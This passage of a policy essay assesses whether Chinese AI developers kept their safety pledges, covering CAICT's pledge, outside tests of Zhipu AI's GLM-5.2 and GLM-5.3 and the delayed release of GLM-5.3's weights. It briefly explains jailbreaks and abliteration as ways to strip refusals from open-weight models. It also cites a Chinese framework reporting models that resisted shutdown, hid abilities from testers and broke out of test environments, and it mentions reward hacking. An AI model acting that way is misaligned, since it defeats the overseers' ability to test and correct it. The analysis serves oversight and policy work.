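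But the ministry does not control the main permission a Chinese chatbot needs. Rules from 2023 require developers to register public chatbots and image generators with the cyberspace authorities and give them access to the model before its release. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) explains that both provincial and national authorities must approve, and that the tests focus on political content, discrimination and commercial violations. Ignoring CAICT's request might annoy an influential ministry, but the pledge gave CAICT no power to block a company's next model.

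The better reason to take the pledge seriously is that earlier ones led to regulation. According to Singer, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge in 2019 and 2020. These became the basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which took effect in 2022 and 2023. The government may likewise later require what the companies have now promised.

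One precedent is weak evidence, and it is unclear how much the pledge influenced regulators, who may have wanted such rules anyway. Even if the pattern holds, a law that closely followed the December 2024 text would require safety teams, testing and disclosure, but it would not require anyone to halt a model, because the companies never promised to.

### The 2025 revision

CAICT and several partners released a new version on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They issued it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the first five clauses unchanged.

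In the revised sixth commitment, companies promise to assess the "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields" and to prevent it in "high-risk scenarios". Yu warned at the same event that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, so these are probably among the scenarios CAICT had in mind, although the clause does not name them. The revision strengthened the promise on misuse but still sets no thresholds. It also dropped the references to agents, embodied intelligence and "uncontrollable elements", which removed the only mention of loss of control.

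A new seventh clause commits companies to join international discussions of AI safety and share their experience of managing risk. It also covers public education and training. CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the pledge into practice through disclosure and "testing and verification" (测试验证). The testing could provide the outside check that the text lacks, depending on who does it and whether anyone publishes the results.

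A website from CAICT and the AIIA listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Qi An-Xin and Sangfor, and the telecom equipment maker ZTE. Concordia AI counted them as joining the original seventeen. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Both accounts could be right if the website carried over the names from December, in which case DeepSeek's signature may apply only to the older text.

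At the AIIA's plenary meeting in February 2026, Yu listed stronger industry self-discipline among the alliance's five priorities for the year. The alliance also presented a second version of its AI safety benchmark and announced a joint initiative on green AI.

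## Have the Chinese companies done what they promised?

The Seoul promise that is easiest to check is the one to publish a safety framework, and none of the three Chinese signatories had done so by the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline. Most of the other promises are harder to judge, because a company could keep or break them without anyone outside noticing. The best evidence concerns Zhipu AI, which released two powerful open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and held back the second for two weeks because it was so good at hacking.

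### The missing frameworks

In December 2025 METR listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese companies had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. So twelve of the seventeen non-Chinese companies had kept this promise.

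MiniMax and 01.AI had an excuse for missing the deadline itself because they joined late, but Zhipu AI had almost nine months to meet it. Zhipu could say it had no Chinese framework to copy only until July 2025, when the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a detailed one for managing frontier risks, as AI Frontiers reported. That framework includes red lines at which a developer should suspend development or deployment, an if-then promise that the Chinese pledge lacks.

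A published framework does not prove that a company is careful. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. But outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with a weak framework, whereas they have to infer Zhipu AI's safety practices from its models.

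### What outside tests found in GLM-5.2

Zhipu AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded them and tested the model on its own servers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it judged the model probably the most capable open-weight one at its release, and about level with the GPT-5.2 that OpenAI had released six months earlier. The results on safety were mixed:

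- CAISI sent 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards.
- On ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw, without a stated malicious purpose, it never refused.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.
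- None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried could hijack the model while it worked as an agent.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, reported worse results. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it. The two evaluations may conflict less than they seem to, because CAISI also saw no refusals when a technical task came with no stated bad motive, and SaferAI's tasks may have been of that kind.

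CAISI's comparison has limits. It tested the American models with their developers' extra filters, and GLM-5.2 without any. This fairly tests what someone who downloads the model gets, but Zhipu AI's own service may have more safeguards. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. CAISI is also part of the US government, China's main rival, although it gave GLM-5.2 credit where the model did well.

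In December 2024, Zhipu AI promised to red-team each model before release and to disclose its safety measures. According to CAISI's assessment, the company reported no results of its own on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. It may have done the testing, but nobody can confirm that from its published results.

### The GLM-5.3 delay, step by step

Two months later Zhipu AI was more open. When it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, it would test and strengthen its controls and give selected security partners access in controlled environments.

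Zhipu AI trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than expected. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2, which is some reason to trust the company's figures.

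Zhipu AI's conduct can be compared with each step in the Seoul text:

| Seoul commitment | What Zhipu AI did with GLM-5.3 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks before release | Ran hacking benchmarks, published scores and brought in outside partners | Largely, for hacking |
| Set thresholds and explain them | Gave a reason for the delay, but no known threshold | No |
| Describe safeguards that keep risk below the threshold | Limited early access and said it would strengthen its controls | Partly |
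| Decide in advance what to do at a threshold | Announced a delay after the model proved stronger than expected | No public sign of it |
| Do not deploy if the safeguards fall short | Released the weights after two weeks | Nobody can tell without a threshold |

The weights became available for download two weeks after the launch, as planned, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The schedule is the weakest part of the episode because Zhipu AI gave a release date before the tests were over, whereas an if-then commitment would have made the release depend on the results. Zhipu AI could still have extended the delay if its partners had found something alarming, but neither Axios nor EconoTimes reports what the partners found or what result would have stopped the release.

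In later tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 completed an attack from start to finish in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), EconoTimes reported, close to the 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. If Zhipu AI had promised to withhold any model that succeeded in more than one attempt in ten, it would have had to keep back GLM-5.3's weights until safeguards lowered the figure. Those safeguards would also have had to survive tampering by anyone who downloaded the model, which I don't expect any company to achieve soon.

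Zhipu AI could also argue that GLM-5.3 was not a frontier model under the Seoul text. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest at hacking of the open-weight models it tested, but about four months behind the American frontier. In that light, the delay is to the company's credit, and it is also the clearest known case of a signatory acting on the open-source clause of the Chinese pledge.

American developers have gone further with comparable models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement, whereas Zhipu AI's restriction was temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that alarm over open weights may be exaggerated, because American and British government testers found in July that Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model, never achieved the most severe outcome on 41 ExploitBench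 tasks. Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3, released only weeks later, make that finding much less reassuring.

### Why open weights are hard to take back

A company cannot recall model weights once it has published them. If someone later discovers a danger, the company can only release a safer version, which users don't have to install. If it ran the model only on its own servers, it could close an account, add a filter, or switch the model off for everyone.

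Users can also remove the safeguards. A model learns to refuse requests through training, and further training can undo this. Another technique, abliteration, finds the internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it treated its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Zhipu AI acknowledged the problem when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that it could not control how people modified or used the model once it had released the weights.

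An open-weight developer has to apply the Seoul promise to halt before it releases a model. It would need to test a version without safeguards, since some users will soon have one, and use the results to decide whether to go ahead.

A delay can still help by giving defenders a head start. Zhipu AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and a delay gives software makers time to repair some of them. Open weights have also helped defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards prevented American models from helping. These are good reasons to publish weights, but published weights are still hard to withdraw.

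### The other signatories

There is less evidence about the other companies. A reader who commented on the AI Frontiers article objected that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed on a CAICT website in July 2025 how they had carried out the December pledge. The reader added that the "second round" DeepSeek was missing from was only a plan for future work. If the comment is right, those companies kept at least part of their promise to be transparent, though the disclosures would be self-reported.

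CAICT could provide an outside check through its AI Safety Benchmark. The first version, in April 2024, tested for traits such as a desire for power, but the results published in early 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these risks, and that CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models. Without names, the results can reveal problems in the industry but can't be used to check whether a particular company kept its promises.

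Some companies have taken further steps. Thirteen signed separate commitments on agent safety in February 2026. In October Concordia AI reported that ByteDance, whose cloud business signed the December pledge, had a new safety department, and that DeepSeek, another signatory, was working to counter reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. It also reported that Moonshot AI was limiting the help its Kimi models give with cyberattacks. Moonshot signed neither pledge in 2024, so companies evidently have reasons to act besides having signed a pledge.

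Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares Chinese and foreign models in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its risk index combines a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards, so a capable model can score low if its safeguards are strong. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers an earlier round, found that the highest index had risen within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. On cyberattacks, scores for models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, which all signed the December pledge, rose at first and then fell.

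The fall suggests that some Chinese safeguards improved, but it is not evidence that the pledge caused the improvement. The findings from 2026 are less encouraging. In May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform may account for some of that increase.

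### What could enforce the pledges in China

The strongest tool is the filing regime, whose binding rules let the authorities keep a public chatbot off the market. But the tests focus on content, and the rules apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not stop a company from developing a dangerous model for its own use.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that officials still cared more about content and information security than about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Several people told the Asia Society that American limits on computing power left Chinese companies with less of it for testing. The shortage may limit large evaluations, but it does not explain why a company would lack a safety framework, since writing one takes no computing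 power.

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers the dangers that the filing regime neglects. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has issued a version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. In the second version, the committee warned that criminals could use open models to build malicious ones. It called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from open models, a remedy the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying.

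TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more direct. It describes models that resisted being shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards of open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also recommends grading risks by a system's use, intelligence and scale and matching the response to the grade, which could become the basis of an if-then rule.

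For now the framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. That gives it more weight than an ordinary recommendation, particularly for companies that need the same regulator's approval for their chatbots.

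A third tool may come from trade law. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws, EconoTimes reported. Sending a restricted model abroad to run on foreign servers would require a licence, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app.

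The draft rules are more lenient towards open weights. They would not cover technology that a company has already published, and ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that they offer automatic licences for open-source releases. If the final rules keep this, a company could face more scrutiny for sending a hacking model to one vetted foreign customer than for releasing it to everyone. The ministries may have good commercial reasons for this, but it is the wrong way round for safety.

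### Companies that answer to the state

Defenders of the Chinese companies can reply that published promises matter less in China because the state can tell a company what to do, and that Chinese companies have no framework because their government has not asked for one. American companies publish frameworks partly to reassure a public and a legislature that have few other ways of controlling them. The law has also played a part there. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

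While the ministries finished the proposed export rules, they required advance registration for certain exports. Six days later, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews. Registering is much easier than writing a framework, but the contrast with MiniMax's missing Seoul framework is some evidence that the company takes government requirements more seriously than voluntary pledges.

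The reply fails for any danger the state has not asked about. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They may have examined the models and found the risk tolerable, or they may not have looked for it. Foreigners cannot tell which, and a downloaded model could harm them too.

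According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing may introduce rules that grow stricter with a model's risk. If regulators made tests for hacking and biological misuse a condition of releasing weights, Chinese companies would probably comply quickly, regardless of any promises they made in Seoul.
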